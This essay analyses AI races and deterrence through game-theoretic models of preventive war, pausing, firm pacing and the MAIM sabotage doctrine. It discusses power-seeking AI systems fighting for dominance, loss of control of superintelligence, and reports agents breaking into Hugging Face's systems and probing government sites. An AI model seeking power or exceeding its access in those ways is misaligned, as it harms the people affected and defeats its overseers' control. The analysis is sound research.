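An uneven distribution of power can be peaceful. Robert Powell (1996) lists Geoffrey Blainey and A. F. K. Organski among scholars who think that peace is more stable when one side is much stronger than when power is balanced. A rapid change in the distribution is more dangerous than an uneven distribution. Powell's work on preventive war treats this as a commitment problem, because a rising state cannot commit to being generous once it is strong.

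Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 today but only 0.1 tomorrow, and a victory today secures the prize for both periods. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, to the declining state. The rising state can offer at most the whole prize today, worth 1. Tomorrow it has no reason to concede more than 0.1, which is all its rival could expect from a war. Peace is worth at most 1.1 to the declining state, so it attacks, even though both states would prefer a credible promise from the rising state to concede more tomorrow.

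This calculation leaves out the losses that war causes. If each side loses an amount c whether they fight today or tomorrow, attacking today is worth 1.4 − c to the declining state. Tomorrow the rising state would concede up to 0.1 + c to avoid a war, so peace could be worth as much as 1.1 + c. The declining state is certain to attack if c is below 0.15. If c is between 0.15 and 0.4, its choice depends on how good a bargain it expects tomorrow. Above 0.4, it has no reason to attack even if it expects to get nothing. The losses from a nuclear war would be far greater than that, though those from sabotaging a rival's data centres might not be.

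The speed of decline also matters. If the probability of winning fell only from 0.7 to 0.5, peace could be worth 1.5, more than the 1.4 from fighting. In this example, AI would create a motive for war if it made that probability fall to 0.1 within a single period, before the two states had time to adjust.

### How much patience restraint requires

Rivals who expect to meet again have a reason to hold back. In the textbook price-cutting game, n companies charge a high price and share a profit of 1 in every round. Any of them can undercut the others and take the whole profit once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. Let δ measure patience, as the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. Restraint pays if:

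(1/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two companies need patience of at least 0.5 to sustain restraint, three need 0.67 and five need 0.8. Each added company reduces every company's share of the gains from restraint, while the reward for cheating stays the same. Adding actors, as Deutsch and Singer advise, therefore makes peace harder to sustain wherever it depends on all of them holding back.

The calculation assumes that the others notice cheating after one round. If they need two rounds, the requirement rises to the square root of 1 − 1/n, which is about 0.71 for two companies and 0.89 for five. AI developers who agreed to slow down would face a similar problem if a secret training run could go undetected for months.

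Restraint is harder still if one side may win outright. Suppose each round carries a 50 percent chance that someone gains a decisive lead and the game ends, leaving nothing more to share. Patience of 0.9 then falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is too low for even two companies to sustain restraint. With the same initial patience, two companies could tolerate a chance of up to 44 percent per round, but five could tolerate only 11 percent. A larger group of AI developers might therefore stop cooperating long before a duopoly would, because its members thought a decisive breakthrough had become slightly more likely.

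### Attack, defence and lag

In *The polarity problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled a conflict between AI systems that seek power for themselves. The first such system can attack as soon as it has prepared, and the second must complete a defence before then. The second starts later by the length of its lag. The first therefore becomes dominant if:

attack time < lag + defence time

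The length of the follower's lag means little unless one knows how long an attack would take. Suppose the lag is six months, about the published gap between American and Chinese models. An attack that took four months to prepare would succeed before the follower had begun its defence. An attack that took twelve months would fail against a defence that took three, since the follower would be ready after nine.

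Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that attack times may well be shorter than both lags and defence times. They draw on research into cybersecurity, where an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has overlooked. The advantage may pass to the defender once both sides invest enough to find most weaknesses. In one of their examples, where the lag is months and attack and defence each take days, they put the leader's chance of victory at 92 percent or higher.

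A leader that could win might still choose not to attack. If it values victory at 1, leaving its rival alone at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If retaliation lowered the value of failure to −2, that threshold would rise to about 87 percent. A 92 percent chance exceeds both thresholds. But if the leader had to defeat four rivals, with an independent 92 percent chance against each, its chance of beating them all would be about 72 percent, so it would attack if failure were worth 0 but not if it were worth −2. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein likewise expect additional rivals to favour defence, especially when no system knows whether it is ahead.

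Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model treats an attack as a simple success or failure, which matters for the dispute about superintelligence. Bostrom imagined a leader with a six-month head start that needs nine months to reach a point of rapid self-improvement and three more to become strongly superintelligent. It would finish three months before its rival began improving rapidly, so a modest lag could become a huge gap in capability. The basic model leaves out this widening gap because the speed of development cancels out when both systems develop at the same pace. A critic of their draft expected more realistic models to favour the leader, which could do more with its extra information and resources than choose once between attacking and defending.

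They also assume one decisive encounter and no bargaining, which excludes the patience that repeated play rewards. Their reason, which is close to Powell's, is that a follower gains little by conceding to a leader that can take the concessions and attack later. The critic replied that AI systems might be able to make agreements they cannot break. Several systems might then act as one, which would make them a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

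Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer a world with several superintelligences, provided that lasting conflict is rare. If each new system had a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single ruling system would have a 90 percent chance of being unfriendly. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side. This argument assumes that whether one system shares humanity's values is independent of whether the others do. If developers all use similar methods, they may all make the same mistake, and adding systems would then add few allies.

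### Where AI strains the assumptions

The assumption that resources are fixed is the easiest to drop, and Wagner also studied systems in which the total can change. In the earlier example, states A, B and C had 50, 35 and 15 units, and none could safely attack. If A's resources triple in a year while those of B and C double, A's share rises to 60 percent and it can defeat the other two together. But a state that can triple its resources through investment has less to gain from seizing someone else's.

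Balancing in these models also requires states to know each other's strength. With unreleased AI models and smuggled chips, neither the United States nor China can be sure of the other's. This gives a world of two powers some of the uncertainty that Waltz associated with a world of many. Whether secrecy makes war more likely depends on whether the parties can bargain. If they can, hidden strength may prevent a settlement that both would accept. If they cannot, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume, a leader unsure of its lead may be less willing to attack.

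Most of this theory also assumes that change is slow enough for other states to respond. Deutsch and Singer explicitly set aside the effects of radical changes in weapons. In Wagner's model, how much a victim keeps depends on how quickly an attacker can absorb its resources compared with how quickly other states can redirect theirs. A cyberattack that did its damage in hours could be over before other states could organize a response.

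Finally, a state that cedes or loses land and factories no longer has them, but a model can be copied. C might give A its best model and still have it, or sell it to B as well, so the payment would no longer shift a fixed amount of power from one state to another. A thief could likewise catch up without weakening the victim in absolute terms. Copying also weakens the argument from attention, since a government running thousands of AI analysts may be able to watch four rivals as closely as one.

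## Why a few near-equal AI powers race, and when they would stop

A developer that tests its systems thoroughly may lose time to one that does not. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off, in which several teams compete to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

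How much risk a team will take depends on its enmity towards the others, e. It values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins and chooses this level of safety, up to a maximum of 1:

safety = lead over the second team / e

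With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If the leader were more careful, the second team would gain by skipping enough precautions to overtake it, so the leader stays at 0.2. Halving the enmity would double the leader's safety level, and a lead of 1 would let the leader take every precaution.

Near-equal teams are therefore especially dangerous. In most cases, the danger also grows with the number of teams and with how much they know about each other. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to teams with maximum enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2.

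| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance reduces the danger because a team that cannot tell how close its rivals are does not know when skimping on safety would help it win. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability, and if skill affects who wins far more than risk-taking does. The winner is then more likely to be a strong team, and strong teams take fewer risks.

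The finding about knowledge assumes that even a tiny lead guarantees victory. In a preliminary draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) also let luck affect who wins. Teams then compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut more corners when they discover they are close. If luck matters enough, the first effect is larger and public knowledge makes the race safer. They also find that the race is more dangerous when the losers' systems can cause disasters, partly because weak teams cut the most corners and partly because every team can rely on the others' precautions instead of taking its own.

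### When a pause would serve a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that each state would do better to keep racing, even if all would be safer stopping. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when this is true. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would be ruinous for both. Pausing removes that risk but slows the state down.

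The outcome depends on four variables. The capability gap is the frontrunner's advantage over the laggard in computing power, research and wealth. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything. The third variable, C, measures how bad a catastrophe from uncontrolled superintelligence would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. Technological uncertainty, σ, is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. When σ is high, a state with a lead is less sure of winning.

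Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds", according to which pairs of choices are stable, meaning that neither state could gain by changing its choice alone:

- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Preemption:** both states race, even if they know that this may end in ruin.
- **Trust:** mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other.
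- **Subversion:** the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

The model has a separate threshold for each state and for each choice its rival might make. If the laggard pauses, the frontrunner does best to pause too when:

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here s is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85, and P is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ. If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, then P is 0.5, B is 1.5 and the threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.6. A state will therefore join a pause if it regards a catastrophe as at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. If its rival is racing, the threshold is about 8.9. Equal states are in the Trust world when this ratio of harm to benefit is between 1.6 and 8.9.

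The same formulas show what happens when one state has a lead.

| Cost of catastrophe, C | Equal states | Frontrunner has a 73% chance of winning | Frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2.5 | Trust | Preemption | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

A pause can be harder to keep when one state has a small lead than when the two are exactly equal. At a cost of 2.5, equal states could pause together. But a laggard with a 27 percent chance of winning would break the pause, because racing alone would raise its chance to 62 percent. The frontrunner would expect this and race as well. A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If the prize, W, fell from 1 to 0.7, the lowest cost at which equal states could pause together would drop from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ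 to 0.2 has almost the same effect, since neither state can then count on a sprint to win.

These thresholds are probably too low for a real moratorium. In the model, two pausing states still share the chances of winning, and the winner gets a perfectly safe superintelligence. A real moratorium would delay superintelligence for both, perhaps for decades, and the system they eventually built might still be dangerous. The 15 percent figure is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues based it on surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers gave catastrophic outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, although median estimates for human extinction are often around 5 percent.

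The model also assumes that both states take the same view of the danger. Suppose instead that two equal states put the harm from a catastrophe at 5 and 1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried state would pause if its rival did, but 5 is below the 8.9 needed for it to pause alone, so it races too. Convincing one government of the danger may therefore achieve nothing if the other remains unconvinced.

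Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real states could choose a middle course, such as continuing development with more safety work, and that politicians facing elections may not pursue their country's long-term interest. They expect additional players to make a moratorium harder. Their evidence that governments are becoming more worried comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, and includes the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park AI summit. It is weak evidence about the current US administration, which has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

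### Whether racing defeats itself

Advocates of racing usually see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best to race whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this reasoning in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and reject it, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if the other does too.

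Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race to superintelligence also make the race dangerous. These assumptions are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. If both are true, a rival that is about to lose has a strong reason to go to war, as in the commitment problem of a declining power. Developers in a hurry are also more likely to lose control of what they build, and a government that controlled superintelligence might no longer need to answer to its citizens.

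This shows that racing is dangerous, but holding back may not be safe either, because a state that pauses while its rival continues may still lose the race and suffer from an accident the rival causes. In the Trust world of Roussel and colleagues, mutual racing is as stable as mutual pausing, and the frontrunner and the laggard each need some reason to expect the other to hold back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that cooperation is achievable, though it depends more on verification and diplomacy than on the structure of the game.

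The best-known case for winning the race is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time to get safety right, because the United States could "cash in" part of that lead on research into alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. He argued that Washington could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this argument, because the leading developer in the model takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

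But a frontrunner that uses its lead for safety becomes less likely to win. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, pausing while the laggard races lowers the frontrunner's chance of winning from 88 percent to 62 percent. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe, from 15 percent when both race to about 6 percent. Whether the pause is worthwhile depends on how the frontrunner compares a catastrophe with defeat, and the calculation leaves out anything the laggard might do besides racing harder.

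Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States could use a lead as Aschenbrenner hoped. For that to work, China would have to refrain from a preventive war and then either accept American terms or be defeated without unacceptable losses to the United States. The United States would also have to still want a safety regime once it was ahead, and an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. The paper's "triple risk" is losing the race, provoking a war and losing control of superintelligence. Dung co-wrote this paper, *Against racing to AGI* and the study by Roussel and colleagues, so the agreement among them is weaker support than agreement among three independent studies.

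Rendall and colleagues' warning about war has limits, some of which they acknowledge. Leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to attack a nuclear power over it, and cyberattacks or strikes on data centres might not stop a determined programme. The danger of war would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

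Both the case for racing and the warning about war would weaken if winning gave no decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent attacker. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. In the formula above, if the winner's advantage is 0, pausing is worthwhile however mild or severe a catastrophe would be. But governments act on what they believe, and even a mistaken fear of a first strike could make them quick to attack in a crisis. Even if Fearon is right, the risk of losing control remains, because it depends on the AI itself and not on whether the AI could disarm a rival.

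Researchers also disagree about whether two states are racing at all. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which would be odd if it were racing. Part of the pressure comes from American technology companies that would benefit from less regulation. China may still start racing if it becomes convinced that the United States already is.

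### When two companies would slow down together

Unlike states, which can claim that their survival is at stake, companies mainly stand to lose profits, but even that can be enough to restrain them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, up to a maximum speed of 1. A safety threshold, representing alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. If it goes above, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits.

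Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, each gains extra profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). When the hazard, the rate at which disasters strike, is below this amount, both firms are better off racing, and no promise to slow down can last. A firm whose rival never slows down would give up more profit growth by slowing down, (1 − g)α, because it would also fall behind. Only a hazard above (1 − g)α rules out a permanent race.

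With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a constant hazard of 0.9, both firms would earn more if both paced themselves, but neither gains by doing so alone. A faster safety threshold helps because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If g rose to 0.9, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and permanent racing at a hazard of 0.9 would be irrational even against a rival that always races.

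Hidden models make this restraint more fragile. If a firm learns about its rival's progress only when a model goes on sale, the rival can build up a lead before anyone responds. With the numbers above and g at 0.5, pacing can survive a delay about seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Developers that see little danger would therefore need to watch each other much more closely than those convinced of grave danger. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any delay.

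In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier model of firms that can stop but never restart, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that very slow detection can lead both firms to race until disaster is certain. Each firm also has to believe that its rival is rational, because stopping is pointless if the rival never will. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection sometimes hurts, because each firm may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which undermines an agreement to stop at once.

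Transparency mostly helps in these models but does harm in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because the information revealed is different. Armstrong's teams make one choice and cannot react to each other, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to take risks. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, as in the repeated games where restraint requires patience. A published benchmark score shows a developer how close its rival is, but knowing whether the rival has started a large training run is more useful for keeping an agreement.

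### Restraint among the developers in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of two leading AI developers described a trust dilemma. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

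A month later, Anthropic made its own promises more dependent on its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and earlier versions promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), version 3.0 dropped that promise for cases in which the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor. The 8 July version kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

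GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* sets out Anthropic's reasons for revising its policy. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The old policy had also given the company a reason not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had let people think its promise to pause was binding, although it had always reserved the right to change the policy.

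The leader in Armstrong's model behaves similarly, taking precautions in proportion to its lead. But if five closely matched companies each committed to pausing only when well ahead, none would have to pause, however dangerous their models became. The lead changes hands about every seven weeks, so a company that did pause might also lose its lead before the pause ended. Hassabis's condition, that everyone else stops too, would at least allow all five to stop at once.

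In September 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic unilaterally committed to accepting the evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). These pledges did not commit either company to slowing down. But if the evaluators were free to report on unreleased models, they could make a later slowdown easier, because each company would learn sooner whether the other was keeping its word.

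Hassabis and Elon Musk also supported Amodei's call, Fudenberg and Koh report. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that asked Washington to back joint work with other countries on the tools that a slowdown in frontier AI would require. The letter implies that the means of coordination do not yet exist. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from competition. Not every developer wanted to slow down. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

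The training pauses of 2026 did not depend on what rivals did. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. In September, OpenAI paused training again and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

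Competition therefore does not prevent all unilateral restraint. These companies stopped after their own systems had caused trouble, when another incident may have seemed worse than losing a few weeks. Pausing briefly for that reason is much easier than slowing down for a year because of a disaster that has not happened. OpenAI began releasing its Astra model six days after restarting the large training run, so a pause of this kind need not change the companies' relative positions much.

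A joint slowdown by the American companies would be easier to arrange than one that included China, but it could not last as long. If Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and keep their present pace, they would catch up about that long after the American companies stopped completely. They might need longer, because part of their progress comes from distilling American models, and a halt would leave them with no newer ones to copy. After several months, the American companies would therefore have to resume, accept the loss of their lead, or persuade the Chinese developers to stop as well.

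## Whether the threat of sabotage could stabilise a US–China duopoly

A state that cannot persuade its rival to slow down might threaten to wreck the rival's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that such threats could keep either superpower from making a bid for dominance. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which a nuclear attack would have destroyed the attacker too. Their argument has four premises:

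1. A rival that alone controls superintelligence threatens a state's survival, and so does a rival that loses control of it.
2. The state can see such a project coming in time to act.
3. It can disrupt the project at a cost it is willing to bear.
4. Each side expects the other to do this, and therefore refrains from trying.

The threatened attacks escalate in steps. A state might start by secretly corrupting a rival's training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. The rival can back down at every step. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next.

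### Prediction and advice

MAIM is partly a prediction about what governments will do and partly advice on how to make it less dangerous. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predicted that it would "become the default regime" as nations recognised the possibility. They advise governments to discuss in advance what would provoke an attack, let rivals inspect data centres and avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that a rival panics. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), they also recommend building data centres in rural areas, where an attack would kill fewer civilians.

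Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that the paper does not clearly separate its prediction from its advice. The difference matters because critics warn that a government with poor intelligence could attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that their advice would reduce it. But if governments would not otherwise attack data centres, adopting MAIM would create the threat it is meant to manage. David Abecassis, in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks why neither government has yet gone beyond export controls to threats or sabotage.

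### Whether a rival's superintelligence threatens survival

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. No promise of peaceful use would reassure its rivals. Even its allies would have reason to worry, since the AI might escape its makers' control.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one state would get so far ahead. China was only about six months behind when they wrote, it might steal the best American models, and it could probably protect its nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. If capability doubled every month, a six-month lag would mean a 64-fold gap. Whether a recursion could sustain that pace is unknown.

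In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, Mazarr argues that progress will be slower and more uneven, with superintelligence emerging through many small steps and reaching some fields long before others. Scientists would still have to test its discoveries and factories would have to build its weapons, which could take years. If so, neither side would suddenly gain absolute power over the other.

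Mazarr reports that Chinese experts, for now, mostly see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Other evidence suggests they could quickly become alarmed. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore see a private American company's breakthrough as a US government project.

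Wildeford and Delaney also think a government would need to be very sure of the danger before it risked a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on rival developers and prepare attacks. That is true of such routine work, but the decision to attack a nuclear power would fall to a head of government.

### Seeing the bid in time

MIRI's essay argues that a red line is useful only if the rival cannot reach its goal without crossing it, the other side can detect the crossing, and both know where the line is. Abecassis thinks a recursion meets all these conditions poorly. By the time a fleet of AIs is doing research, the other side may have almost no time left to respond. The rival could also approach the line gradually, giving its AI a little more of the research each month, so that no single step seems worth a war.

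Drawing the line earlier, at the capabilities that make a recursion possible, creates other difficulties. A developer trying to build a better programming assistant will probably also produce a model that is better at AI research. A foreign government would have to judge these capabilities from outside, when even developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do and often find ways to improve it after training.

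Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have a recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves enough time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. But a rise in AI's share of a laboratory's research from 60 to 70 percent produces no event as noticeable as the collapse of a power grid.

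Jason Ross Arnold's essay for AI Frontiers focuses on the difficulty of monitoring a rival's progress. Spies can see chips and data centres, but these are poor evidence of progress in algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Intelligence agencies would have to watch many laboratories at once, and progress may come in bursts too fast for them to follow. Spying on a rival's progress also looks much like stealing its secrets, so it could worsen the tensions it is supposed to manage.

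A government could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or see one where none exists. In Arnold's example, the United States notices that China is stockpiling advanced chips and prepares to attack, although China is only planning a national cloud service. False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival is making a bid in 2 percent of months, and analysts raise the alarm in 90 percent of those months and in 5 percent of the others. Only about 27 percent of their alarms would be real.

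Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely but say that this applies to every race for superintelligence. They propose that states demand inspections under threat of sabotage. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when its threat applies. A state might avoid this problem by threatening targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but that would be a kind of blackmail.

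Abecassis would instead draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to monitor and stop, and an earlier line would leave more time to correct a mistake. But it would also delay many of the benefits of advanced AI.

### What sabotage could achieve

Hendrycks and Khoja have good reasons to think AI projects are vulnerable. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all this would take time and money that developers would rather spend on the race.

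Damaging an AI project is easier than ending it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could go back to an earlier saved version. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but in the exercises he had seen so far, even unrestricted cyber warfare or missile strikes had not stopped AI development.

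Mazarr had already criticised MAIM in a RAND commentary with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also asked why sabotage would deter anyone, since a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed.

A calculation supports their second objection. Suppose that winning is worth ten times what the project costs, that the project succeeds unless a rival sabotages it, and that successful sabotage destroys only the project. The project is worth attempting unless sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of success. If the attack also inflicted a punishment as large as the prize, a 45 percent chance would be enough to deter the attempt. Threatening to punish a rival therefore works with much less reliable weapons than threatening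 only to stop its project. Threatening punishment is also more likely to start a war, because the punishment has to extend beyond AI.

Abecassis acknowledges that a cautious government might give up at lower odds, because it would dislike losing a huge investment. Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can be useful even against a determined rival, because the rival has to spend money on defence and reveals its intentions if it fortifies its projects and refuses to negotiate. They also hope that MAIM will be needed for only some years, until states move to a regime they can verify better. On that view, delaying superintelligence is worth more than if sabotage had to prevent it for ever.

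A state considering sabotage must also fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Secret sabotage is less likely to provoke such a response, but AI may make it harder by improving surveillance and cyber defence. *Against racing to AGI* warns that MAIM would then depend on missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

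### Comparison with nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence has four features that threats to sabotage AI mostly lack.

| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Threats to sabotage AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible forces | Each side can count many of the other's weapons and see an attack coming | Data centres are visible, but the abilities of the models inside are not |
| Assured retaliation | Enough weapons survive a first strike to devastate the attacker | A state must act before its rival finishes and may lose the means to act afterwards |
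| Clear threshold | A missile launch is unmistakable | AI research becomes more automated by degrees |
| Lasting damage | A destroyed city takes decades to recover | Developers can restore saved models and rebuild data centres |

The lack of retaliation under MAIM matters most for stability. Under MAD, a government that receives an ambiguous warning can wait, because its submarines could still strike back after an attack. Under MAIM, a government that waits could lose its only chance to act. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM inverts the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first.

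Hendrycks and Khoja think MAD is the wrong standard for judging MAIM. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, in which the attacker acts before the weapon exists. In their view, a state can disrupt a project without waiting for an attack, and the threat may deter a rival even if nobody can prove who carried out earlier sabotage. They add that MAD has worked although reality never fully matched its assumptions. These are fair answers to the objection that sabotage is hard to attribute, but states would still be under pressure to act early.

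A closer counterpart to nuclear deterrence would protect AI projects instead of threatening them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons for AI. One suggests that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney describe a similar option, in which the United States would fortify its data centres and promise massive retaliation for any attack on them. This would make sabotage less tempting but would not restrain the AI race.

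### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

If advanced AI could neutralise a country's nuclear forces, the fear behind MAIM would be justified. Rendall and colleagues describe the main ways it might do so. AI could help an attacker find and destroy submarines and mobile missile launchers, or operate a missile defence good enough to stop any missiles that survived the attack. Cyberattacks might also damage a country's nuclear command without its leaders noticing, so that they entered a crisis believing they could still retaliate.

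An attack would have to be extraordinarily reliable. If the defender has 100 nuclear missiles and the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each one, before or after launch, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of stopping them all. At 99.9 percent per missile, the chance rises to 90 percent. A single flaw in the command system could improve the attacker's odds by disabling many missiles at once, but the attacker's leaders could never fully test the plan, and they could lose their cities if it failed.

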